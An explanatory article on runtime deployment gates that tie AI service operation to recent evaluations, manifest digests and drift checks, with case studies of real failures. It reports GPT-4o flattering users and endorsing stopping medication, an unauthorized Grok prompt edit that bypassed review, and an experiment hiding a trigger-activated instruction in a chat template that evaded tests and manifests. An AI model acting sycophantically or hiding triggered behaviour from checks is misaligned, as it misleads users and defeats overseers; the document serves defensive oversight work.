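# Runtime deployment gates for AI systems: evaluation recency, integrity checks and drift

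## What a runtime deployment gate is

A runtime deployment gate is a check that stops an AI service from answering unless stated conditions hold. A full gate checks how recently the system was tested for safety, whether the software now running is the same software that was tested, and whether requests and answers still look as they did at the time of the test. The gate runs when the service starts and at short intervals until the service stops.

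A hypothetical hospital group uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, and the hospital group runs it on its own servers. The service handles 20,000 messages a day. Whenever the service starts, the gate runs its checks and, if all of them pass, issues a lease, which is a permission to serve that lapses after a short time unless the gate renews it. If the lease lasts fifteen minutes, the gate repeats the checks four times an hour, and a service that passed in the morning can lose its permission by the afternoon. About 200 messages arrive in fifteen minutes if they are spread evenly over the day, so roughly that many drafts could still go out after the service stops meeting a condition. When the gate refuses permission, staff write the replies themselves.

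### Terms

An inference service is software that accepts requests, runs a trained model on them and returns the answers. Besides the model, the hospital's service includes a prompt, the standing instructions that forbid the model to change a dose; an adapter, a small file of extra weights that suits the model to the hospital's tone; a filter on the drafts; and a retrieval source with opening hours and treatment guidelines. The configured system is the model together with its prompts, adapters, filters, tools, retrieval sources and serving software. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for getting from test results to deployment decisions, uses the term more broadly, to include permissions, workflow and the setting in which the system operates. Srivastava argues that a model with good benchmark scores can still do harm once somebody connects it to a tool that moves money or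 a document store that contains untrusted text.

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that together form a typical AI stack and found 11,508 packages containing about 392 million lines of code. The count includes software for data collection and training as well as serving, so the hospital would depend on less code than this, but still far more than anyone could inspect by hand.

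An evaluation is a set of tests run on a configured system at a known time, with recorded results. The hospital might write test messages that describe a stroke or an overdose and count how often the draft fails to send the patient to emergency care. If it finds no failures in 299 such messages, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Srivastava gives the standard formula for this upper bound, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) after zero failures in *n* trials. The claim holds only if the trials are independent and the test messages resemble those that real patients send.

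Gates identify software by its digests. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A manifest lists every component of the configured system with its digest. A signature is a value that the signer computes with a secret key; anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed and that the signed content has not changed since. An attestation is a signed statement that a fact holds for the thing with a given digest, for example that the system with this manifest passed the emergency-message test on 1 September. The manifest has to cover more than the weights, because the software that loads a model file can change while the file stays identical. *Modelstamp* (2026), a small library for saving and loading models, therefore records the versions of selected software packages with the model's digest and compares both before it opens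 the file.

Drift is a change over time in what the system receives or in how it answers. Input drift is a change in the distribution of requests relative to a reference period, whose data form the baseline. For example, the hospital's messages may be mostly about influenza in January. Output change means that the system answers the same requests differently. Drift matters to a gate because the 1-in-100 bound applies to the service only while patients' messages resemble the test messages. It can therefore stop applying even when every file is the same.

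A gate fails closed if the service refuses whenever a check fails or cannot finish, and fails open if the service continues anyway. A bad result and a missing result may deserve different treatment. The hospital could refuse at once when a digest does not match, yet keep serving for an hour when the server that holds its evaluation records has crashed. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a protocol for checking compliance evidence at the moment of a transaction, has operators decide in advance how to handle such outages, with options ranging from an extra verification step to refusal. It forbids silently assuming that an earlier result still holds. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes a signature check for models with a "warn" setting that fails open, so the service reports a failed check but starts anyway. The paper describes this setting as temporary, for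 use during migration, and warns operators not to mistake it for a security control.

### The rule

The hospital's service may answer at time *t* only if

$$(t - t_e \le A)\;\wedge\;(\text{no invalidating change since } t_e)\;\wedge\;(D_t = M)\;\wedge\;(d_i < \theta_i \text{ for every } i)$$

Here $t_e$ is the time of the latest evaluation that the configured system passed, $A$ is the age limit, $M$ is the manifest from that evaluation, $D_t$ is the same manifest computed from the components running now, and each $d_i$ is a drift measure with threshold $\theta_i$. The sign ∧ means "and", so the gate refuses if any condition fails. The age limit and the ban on invalidating changes form the recency condition, the comparison with the manifest is the integrity condition, and the thresholds form the drift condition.

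If the hospital evaluated its system on 1 September and set the limit at 90 days, the evaluation is valid through 30 November. The service stops on 1 December whether or not the system has changed. If a technician edits the prompt in October to mention a new vaccination clinic, the prompt's digest changes and the service stops at the next renewal. The service also stops if a wave of influenza shifts the mix of messages past its threshold, even if no file has changed.

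An invalidating change is an event that means the old results no longer apply, even if no file changes. For example, the hospital might open the service to its children's clinics, or a researcher might publish a new way of getting the model to ignore its instructions. The gate cannot detect such events by comparing digests, so somebody has to enter them in its records. This part of the rule therefore depends more on people's diligence than the other parts do.

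A gate limits the age of an evaluation because the other checks catch only what somebody thought to measure or record. An evaluation can go out of date even when the files match, the drift measures are low and nobody has recorded an invalidating change. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that evidence decays as the world around the system changes, for example when users adapt or regulations shift. The age limit is crude because it also halts systems that have nothing wrong with them. Under the paper's proposal, the interval would depend on the estimated rate at which a given kind of evidence decays, instead of on calendar convention.

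Outside AI evaluation, *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) applies an age limit to integrity evidence in a test system that links vehicles to roadside equipment. The system refuses to authorise an action when that evidence is too old, even if it shows no tampering. Because several conditions can fail together, the system reports causes in a fixed order: integrity, then age of the evidence, then lateness of the decision. The hospital would also need such an order, because a mismatched digest may call for a security investigation, while a lapsed evaluation may only call for new tests.

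### Content filters and release decisions

A content filter checks individual requests or answers. For example, in *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models, the software checks the incoming message, classifies its intent, retrieves supporting text and checks the answer before release. It handles each request independently of the others. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls that operate while a model is in use, found content filters at all four vendors in its sample (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI).

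A gate checks the system, and the result applies to every request until the next check. The hospital's filter may block a draft that recommends a dangerous dose even though the system has passed the gate's check, and the gate may halt the service on a day when the filter would have passed every draft. *SAFESHIELD* keeps its rules in configuration files so that operators can revise the safeguards, or swap the underlying model, without rebuilding the rest. But if the system is behind a gate, either change breaks the match with the manifest, and the service stays down until someone evaluates the new combination or decides that the old results still apply to it.

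A release decision, by contrast, is a judgement that people make once, before a system goes into use. Software can enforce part of it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a promotion gate that allows, quarantines or blocks a model before it enters training or deployment. But a check made at that point doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* gives an example from ordinary software. Google Cloud's admission check examines containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) when an operator deploys them. If the operator later tightens the policy, containers already running keep running, even if the new policy would have blocked them.

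*SAGE* (2026), a design for controls around generative AI, separates signed admission, which follows capability tests and independent approval, from the controls that act on the live system. A runtime deployment gate connects the two stages. People choose the tests, the age limit for evaluation results and the thresholds, and the gate enforces those choices between release decisions.

### Where the idea comes from

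The integrity condition comes from signed software. Google (2019) described an internal check that lets a program run on the company's servers only after its code and configuration have been reviewed and authorised. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, the check blocks non-compliant programs at deployment, and a second process examines running programs at least once a day and notifies their owners of violations. In an emergency, a developer can override the block by filing a justification, which the system logs and sends to the security team.

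A close precedent for recency in the same field is Kyverno's *Require Image Vulnerability Scans*, a sample policy for Kubernetes, which is software that starts and supervises containers across many servers. The policy checks for a signed vulnerability scan that finished no more than 168 hours ago, because people keep finding new vulnerabilities in software that has not changed. The published sample only reports violations, but the documentation for Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, gives a policy with the same limit that blocks them. Expiring certificates work on a similar principle. A browser warns users about a website whose certificate has lapsed, even if the site is otherwise sound. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* applies the principle to model signing, using certificates that are valid just long enough to sign one model.

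The drift condition comes more from fields that relied on statistical models before language models existed. According to Srivastava's summary, United States supervisory guidance for banks from 2011 called for validation before use, continued monitoring, and documented decisions about changes. The guidance that replaced it in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI models. Medicine also has reason to monitor its prediction models, because patients and treatments change.

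### How much of it exists

Signature checks on models are in use, though not widely. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a tool that verifies a model's signature before a service starts and blocks the start if verification fails. The undated post calls the tool an early proof of concept, but Red Hat now lists it in its catalogue of software for business customers. The abstract of DevConf.CZ's June talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026) says that operators sign and verify container images but "almost never do" the same for AI models.

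Monitoring of running systems tends to end in an alert. Google's daily process notifies owners. Google Cloud's continuous validation checks the age and attestations of running containers and logs violations, but never terminates anything. Both examples concern software packages, but drift monitors for models probably work the same way. Some operators may not measure drift at all. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that AI systems degrade silently instead of crashing, while the usual monitoring focuses on response times and error rates.

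Machine-enforced expiry of safety evaluations is still mostly theoretical. None of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari's survey makes service depend on the age of an evaluation, and none of the vendors signs its evaluation results, so a gate would have no attestation from them to check. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found no complete chain from a published safety evaluation to the model that answers users. Srivastava proposes a register in which evidence carries an expiry date, but the register only reports when an authorisation needs review. Srivastava also states that nobody has yet validated the method in practice.

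The research literature documents no production service that enforces recency, integrity and drift conditions together, though some company may run one without having described it. The hospital could download the signature check today and could probably adapt the one-week scan rule to its own evaluation records, but it would have to build its own connection from a drift monitor to a refusal.

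## The failures such gates are meant to prevent

Several companies and one university hospital have described failures of AI services in use, in enough detail to consider whether a gate would have prevented them. None of these services is known to have had a full gate, so the answers here are judgements. They assume a gate like the hospital group's, with a fifteen-minute lease and a manifest that covers prompts and serving software.

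A changed system goes back into service once it passes new tests. The integrity condition therefore prevents a failure only if the change would have failed those tests, or if the person who made the change would never have submitted it for testing.

### A prompt changed without permission

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things. Users noticed, and the incident lasted several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Cheddar reports that xAI explained what had happened nearly two days after the edit. The company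 does not appear to have said how many people received such replies.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. After the May incident it promised further checks on employees' edits and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its prompts so that, in the words of the statement quoted by IT-Online, the public could review "every prompt change". That helps outsiders only if the service really runs the published text.

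The integrity condition would very likely have stopped this failure. The edited prompt has a different digest, so Grok would have lost its permission to serve by about 3:30 a.m. This assumes that the person who evaded the review could not also replace the manifest, but somebody with that much access might have done both.

Grok failed again on 8 July 2025, posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler. xAI noticed the replies that morning, and Grok stopped replying that evening. xAI attributed the behaviour to one of its own updates, which had introduced "deprecated code" and left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In xAI's account, reproduced by Willison (2025), its engineers experimented with Grok's instructions and traced the behaviour to three passages. One told Grok not to fear offending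 politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

The instruction about tone looks harmless unless the post is racist, so a reviewer could easily have approved it. A test with extremist posts would probably have exposed the problem. If xAI had not tested the update at all, the integrity condition would have blocked it until someone did, but it is unclear what testing xAI had done.

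### Faults in serving

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that worsened its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. The company attributes all three to its infrastructure.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could accept much longer texts. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected more than others because, after one request reached the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. Anthropic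 corrected the routing on 4 September and finished extending the fix to all platforms on 18 September.

The second fault came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that rarely belong in the context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. It affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

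The third fault was the hardest to find. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), then samples from the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for an error that sometimes dropped the most likely token. In late August 2025 it deployed a rewrite that it believed fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for Google's TPU chips. The bug sometimes produced completely wrong lists of likely tokens, but only for certain models and batch sizes, and it appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, found user reports consistent with it in Opus 3, and never reproduced it in Sonnet 4.

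Users had complained since early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it began investigating only late in the month. Its own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred.

The hospital group's test could miss a fault of this size. If 0.8% of the group's requests went to the wrong server, 160 drafts a day would be affected. On average, two or three of the test's 299 messages would go to that server, but there is a 9% chance that none would. Even a perfect score would not rule out the fault, because its rate is below the 1-in-100 bound.

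The integrity condition would therefore probably not have caught any of the three faults. The deployments behind them would have changed a digest and triggered new tests, but Anthropic was already running benchmarks and safety evaluations and trying changes on small groups first, and none of these checks caught the faults. The compiler bug was in software that had not changed, so its digest would have matched throughout.

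Drift measures might have worked better. Counting characters from unexpected scripts takes little compute, and Anthropic later added a test of that kind to its deployment process. Measuring request length on each group of servers would also have revealed an unexpected stream of short requests at servers meant for long ones. We cannot tell whether an operator would have chosen either measure beforehand. Anthropic's main remedy was to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, which tests for the problem more directly than checking files does.

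### Updates that passed their tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

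According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear to them that the model was misbehaving. They edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode therefore lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so at most that many people were affected, and probably far fewer.

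The update had been through OpenAI's normal review. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that steers the model during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update generally did well on the prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the update.

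A gate would probably have passed this update on recency and integrity, because the tests were recent and covered the deployed model. A drift measure of how often ChatGPT agrees with its users might have flagged it. However, an operator that replaces a model on purpose normally resets the baseline for its answers, so it is unclear whether the measure would have detected the change.

The gate might also have hindered the repair. Sunday night's edit changed the prompt, so a strict gate would have halted ChatGPT until somebody tested the new combination or overrode the gate. Restoring the previous version would have been simpler, because OpenAI had already evaluated it.

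In April 2026 Anthropic published a comparable account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results in exchange for much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
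- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. It removed the line four days later, after a broader set of tests had shown a 3% drop on one evaluation.

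The second and third changes had passed Anthropic's checks. The caching bug got through code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by staff. The prompt line had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. According to InfoQ (2026), one reason was that employees used different builds of the program from the public. A 3% drop is also hard to detect in a small test. If a system's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, an operator testing each version on separate items would need about 2,900 items per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

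The integrity condition would probably have caught none of the three changes, since Anthropic knew about each one and had tested it. Anthropic found nothing wrong with the servers that run the model. The faults were in the product built around it, so a gate that covered only the servers would have missed them too.

The evidence for drift monitoring is a little better. In an independent audit described by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code first. An operator could have measured that change from ordinary logs. However, InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, and nobody has shown that a threshold set in advance would have been crossed before the complaints began. Outsiders who notice such a change can seldom explain it. *The Model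 You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, for example, reports differences between languages in probes of a live service but could not trace them to a particular mechanism.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an update to GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, even though its own tests had shown a decline. The update made the model briefer and less flattering. Infobae, citing OpenAI's safety document, reports that the new version makes more factual errors than the previous one on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 after adjustment for length. On a test of mental-health situations, its score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, the fall is about 2.2 times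 the standard error of the difference and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Nobody has tied this update to harm, and OpenAI disclosed the results, so it is a weaker case than the others. It does show that the choice of pass mark can determine whether a gate blocks an update. A gate that required a HealthBench score of at least 45 would have allowed this one, while a gate that forbade a drop of more than two points would have blocked it. Recency and integrity checks would not have changed either result, because the tests were new and covered the version OpenAI released.

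### A change in the patients

The last case involves an older kind of model, the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. It alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported getting too many, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

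*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% to 10% of patients set off an alert on a given day. Three weeks after that case, the share was 21%. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share generally rose in the larger hospitals and varied more among the smaller ones.

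Accounts differ on how far the alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), call them spurious and argue that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One author chairs the Michigan committee that withdrew the model, so the letter is close to a first-hand account. Wong and colleagues, who did not measure accuracy, are more cautious. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Sicker patients could set off more alerts even if the model worked as well as before.

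Judging by these figures, the drift condition would probably have caught the shift. With a threshold of 1.5 times the usual share of patients with alerts, or about 13.5%, the average across the 24 hospitals would have triggered the gate in the week beginning 14 days after the first case, when the share was 15%. That is perhaps a week before Michigan's clinicians acted. But it is easy to find a threshold that works after seeing the data, and a single hospital's figures are noisier than an average. If the alerts were accurate, the gate would also have switched off a useful warning during the worst weeks of the pandemic.

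The integrity condition would not have helped, since nothing suggests that the software had changed. Under the recency condition, the age limit would have stopped the model only if its evaluation happened to expire that spring, but a committee could have stopped it at once by recording the pandemic as an invalidating change.

The model also had weaknesses before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later work that found the model no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests. A gate that required the model to pass an evaluation on the hospital's own patients might therefore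 have kept it out of use altogether, depending on the pass mark.

### Cases against conditions

No single condition would have prevented all of these failures. The integrity condition would clearly have caught only the May edit to Grok's prompt, which nobody had evaluated. Anthropic's 2025 faults arose in how its models were served, Michigan's patients changed while its software stayed the same, and GPT-4o passed its evaluation. Where a system passed its tests and still failed, better tests would have helped more than stricter enforcement of the ones the company had.

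None of the cases clearly supports an age limit on evaluations, because the changes caused harm within days or weeks, well within the 90 days that the hospital group allows. Support for expiry has to come from other evidence, such as the faulty test environments that came to light in 2026. Most of these failures became public because users or nurses complained, so the selection probably misses less noticeable failures. It also includes no malicious model file and no alias that a provider re-pointed to a new model.

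All entries in the table are judgements. "Would have caught" means that the condition would probably have stopped the service before people did.

| Case | Kind of failure | Recency | Integrity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Unevaluated change | Would not have caught | Would have caught | Cannot be told |
| Grok's update, July 2025 | Operator's own change, testing unclear | Would not have caught | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
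| Anthropic's three faults, August–September 2025 | Faults in serving | Would not have caught | Would not have caught | Cannot be told |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Passed evaluation | Would not have caught | Would not have caught | Cannot be told |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Passed or accepted after testing | Would not have caught | Would not have caught | Cannot be told |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | Released with a known decline | Would not have caught | Would not have caught | Cannot be told |
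| Michigan's sepsis model, 2020 | Change in the world | Cannot be told | Would not have caught | Would have caught |

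## Linking an evaluation to the system being served

The integrity condition can detect an unevaluated change only if the operator has recorded exactly what it evaluated. A model's public name is not enough, because the provider can change the system behind it. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) call a safety claim "unbound" if nobody can later tell from the identifier which configuration the evaluator tested. An unbound claim may have been true of the tested system, but a gate cannot use it to check whether the running system is the same one.

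Published results often lack the necessary detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model and metric combinations, the results were missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Sources also used different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4".

### From files to a signed statement

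The hospital group can link an evaluation to its service in five steps:

1. List the components of the configured system.
2. Compute a digest of each component from the files that the server loads, since a copy in the developers' archive may differ.
3. Write the names and digests into a manifest, and compute a digest of the manifest itself.
4. Run the tests on that system, through the same software that will handle patients' messages. Then recompute the digests, in case somebody changed a file during the tests.
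5. Sign a statement that carries the manifest's digest, the version of the test suite, the results, the date and the evaluator's name.

The manifest needs a fixed order and format, because even an extra space would change its digest. For the statement, the hospital could follow in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which belongs to an open framework for signed records about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which gives the software's name and digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim. Another field identifies the type of claim. In simplified form, the hospital's statement might read:

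```
Subject:      reply-drafting service
              manifest digest 7d3f...
Claim type:   safety evaluation
Claim:        test suite    emergency messages, version 3
              result        0 failures in 299 messages
              date          1 September 2026
              evaluator     clinical safety team
Signature:    e19b...
```

The statement stays outside the manifest, because adding it would change the digest that it refers to.

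Suppose in October a technician changes one line of the system prompt from "Never change a dose" to "Never change a dose unless the patient asks". At the next renewal, the gate recomputes the digests. The digests below are invented and shortened.

| Component | Digest on 1 September | Digest now |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at the precision served | 91c0 | 91c0 |
| Adapter | 3fa8 | 3fa8 |
| System prompt and chat template | 5e7a | **c218** |
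| Filter | b640 | b640 |
| Tools (an empty list) | 00d9 | 00d9 |
| Retrieval index | 8c15 | 8c15 |
| Sampling settings | f27b | f27b |
| Serving software | 6ae3 | 6ae3 |
| **Whole manifest** | 7d3f | **04be** |

The new prompt gives the manifest a new digest. No signed statement refers to that digest, so the gate does not renew the lease. Staff can see at once from the separate entries that the prompt changed. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in a test deployment. Altering the prompt changed the digest from one beginning c23ca1 to one beginning f957c9, and the other five entries still matched.

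Someone who can edit the prompt might also try to replace the manifest, but they would need the evaluator's secret key to sign a statement for the new one. Publishing the approved digests adds some protection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that public funding agencies sign their manifests and store them in a transparency log, a public record meant to expose later changes. An agency then cannot quietly change which configuration counts as correct.

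None of this helps if an intruder controls the program that computes the digests, because that program could return the old values whatever the server was running. Su and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method. They suggest that evaluation reports state how the operator obtained each digest, since a signed build record or a hardware check is stronger evidence than the operator's word.

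### What the manifest should include

Ristea and Mavroudis include in the configuration anything that may materially affect the behaviour under test, even the hardware and the software that routes each request to a server. For the hospital, some of the less obvious entries matter most, including precision and the list of tools. Precision is the number of bits that store each weight. Operators often round the weights to save memory, which changes the file and sometimes the model's answers. The manifest should include the list of tools even when it is empty, so that adding the first tool changes a digest.

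The adapter needs its own entry because a good result for the original model may not hold after its weights are updated. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses theory and experiments to argue that testing a model's visible answers cannot reliably show whether it will stay safe after an update. The hospital should therefore test the model with the adapter loaded.

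Su and colleagues changed two things that their six-component manifest did not cover. The first was the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each choice of word. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of the outputs on 120 tasks, yet every digest matched. The second was the chat template, the text that serving software wraps around each message before passing it to the model. Inserting an instruction there changed 77.5% of the outputs, again without a mismatch.

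In a more worrying experiment, the researchers hid an instruction in the template that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. The system made the same decisions as before on the ordinary tests, which did not contain the word, but 86% of its outputs were harmful on 58 requests that did. Neither the tests nor the manifest detected the change. When the researchers put a similar instruction in the system prompt, which the manifest did cover, the digest revealed it, but the ordinary tests still did not.

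A theorem in the same paper shows why more testing may not help. Let ε be the average difference between two systems' answers on the test messages, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution of answers) to 1 (no overlap at all). After *N* tests, the chance of flagging the altered system exceeds the chance of wrongly flagging the original by at most *N*ε. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that gap is at most three percentage points for the hospital's 299 messages. If ε is zero, no number of messages is enough to tell the systems apart. The trigger experiments suggest that ε was at or near zero, but they do not prove it was exactly zero, since matching decisions on 120 tasks could still hide small differences.

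Using a language model, GPT-5-nano, as the grader instead of simple rules didn't help either. The rules accepted 88.6% of the outputs from altered systems, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%. Some of that increase is general leniency, because GPT-5-nano also accepted more of the outputs from the unaltered system (99.7% against 97.6%). But the gap in acceptance rates between the unaltered and altered systems also shrank, from 9.0 points to 5.6.

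Including everything also has a drawback, because harmless changes can stop the service. Su and colleagues reworded a prompt without changing its meaning and, separately, installed a minor software update. All the decisions stayed the same, but the digests no longer matched. At the hospital, a harmless edit such as the one about the vaccination clinic would stop the service, just as the new line about doses would. How often harmless edits would interrupt a real service is unknown. Su and colleagues leave to future work how often deployed systems depart from their declared configuration.

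The retrieval index, the searchable copy of the hospital's documents, is the hardest case because it includes opening hours, which change often. If the index were left out of the manifest, anyone who can edit a document could slip in an instruction to the model. One compromise is to include the treatment guidelines in the manifest and keep the opening hours outside it, in a separate file that accepts only days, times and clinic names. The manifest would also include the software that enforces this restriction.

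For small edits to the prompt, a reviewer could sign a second statement, naming both digests, to confirm that the results for the old manifest also apply to the new one, perhaps after a shorter round of tests. This keeps the chain of custody intact, but it relies on the reviewer to recognize when a short edit, such as "unless the patient asks", is not a minor one.

### What providers disclose

The hospital group can build a manifest because it has all the files. Most users of large models instead send requests through an API, an interface that lets their software use a model on somebody else's servers. They have none of the files and depend on what the provider publishes.

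*Silent Updates* covered nine companies that offer their own models this way, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts, which run models from several developers. It used 29 questions about matters such as version names, change notes and safety evaluations, and four more about the hosts. One person assigned all the scores using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently. Where every company scored zero, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

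| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can fix to one version | 5 |
| A list of the snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to trace a response back to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 |

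Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot it evaluated, and the paper classifies its case as only partial. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not connect either name to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a snapshot that customers can request.

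*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit of thirteen providers (seven developers and six hosts) presented at ICML 2026, also found no complete chain of custody. Its standard was somewhat different. It looked for a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation, as well as a named version and a way to identify the version in use. (*Silent Updates* proposes its own triggers for re-evaluation.) The two audits support each other only to a limited extent, because both relied on public documentation and their samples probably overlap, given how few large providers there are.

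The ICML audit also probed live services in four ways. Besides comparing languages, it looked at safety responses that redirect the user without refusing, compared different endpoints for DeepSeek V3, and repeated fixed requests over 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four. The audit describes the probes as limited illustrations, and none of them shows that a provider served a system other than the one it had evaluated. Both audits found that an outsider cannot check whether the two systems are the same, so a provider with excellent internal records could still score zero.

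### One name, several systems

DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` shows how often a system can change under one name. According to *Silent Updates*, the alias has been available since May 2024, and DeepSeek's notes record ten releases behind it over nineteen months, or roughly one every two months. A customer with a 90-day age limit on evaluations should therefore expect the model to change at least once before an evaluation expires. DeepSeek published these changes, but a customer's software would have kept working even if nobody read the notes. Anthropic and Google also document aliases that move to newer models. Using a snapshot identifier avoids this particular problem.

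Hosts can serve the same model differently. Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI states the precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq does not state it for the same model. Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An evaluation on one host is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both use the same model name.

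The forum post *the name is not the model* reports a difference between two routes to the same model. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged prompt, while on the other route none did. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and the caller could not tell which.

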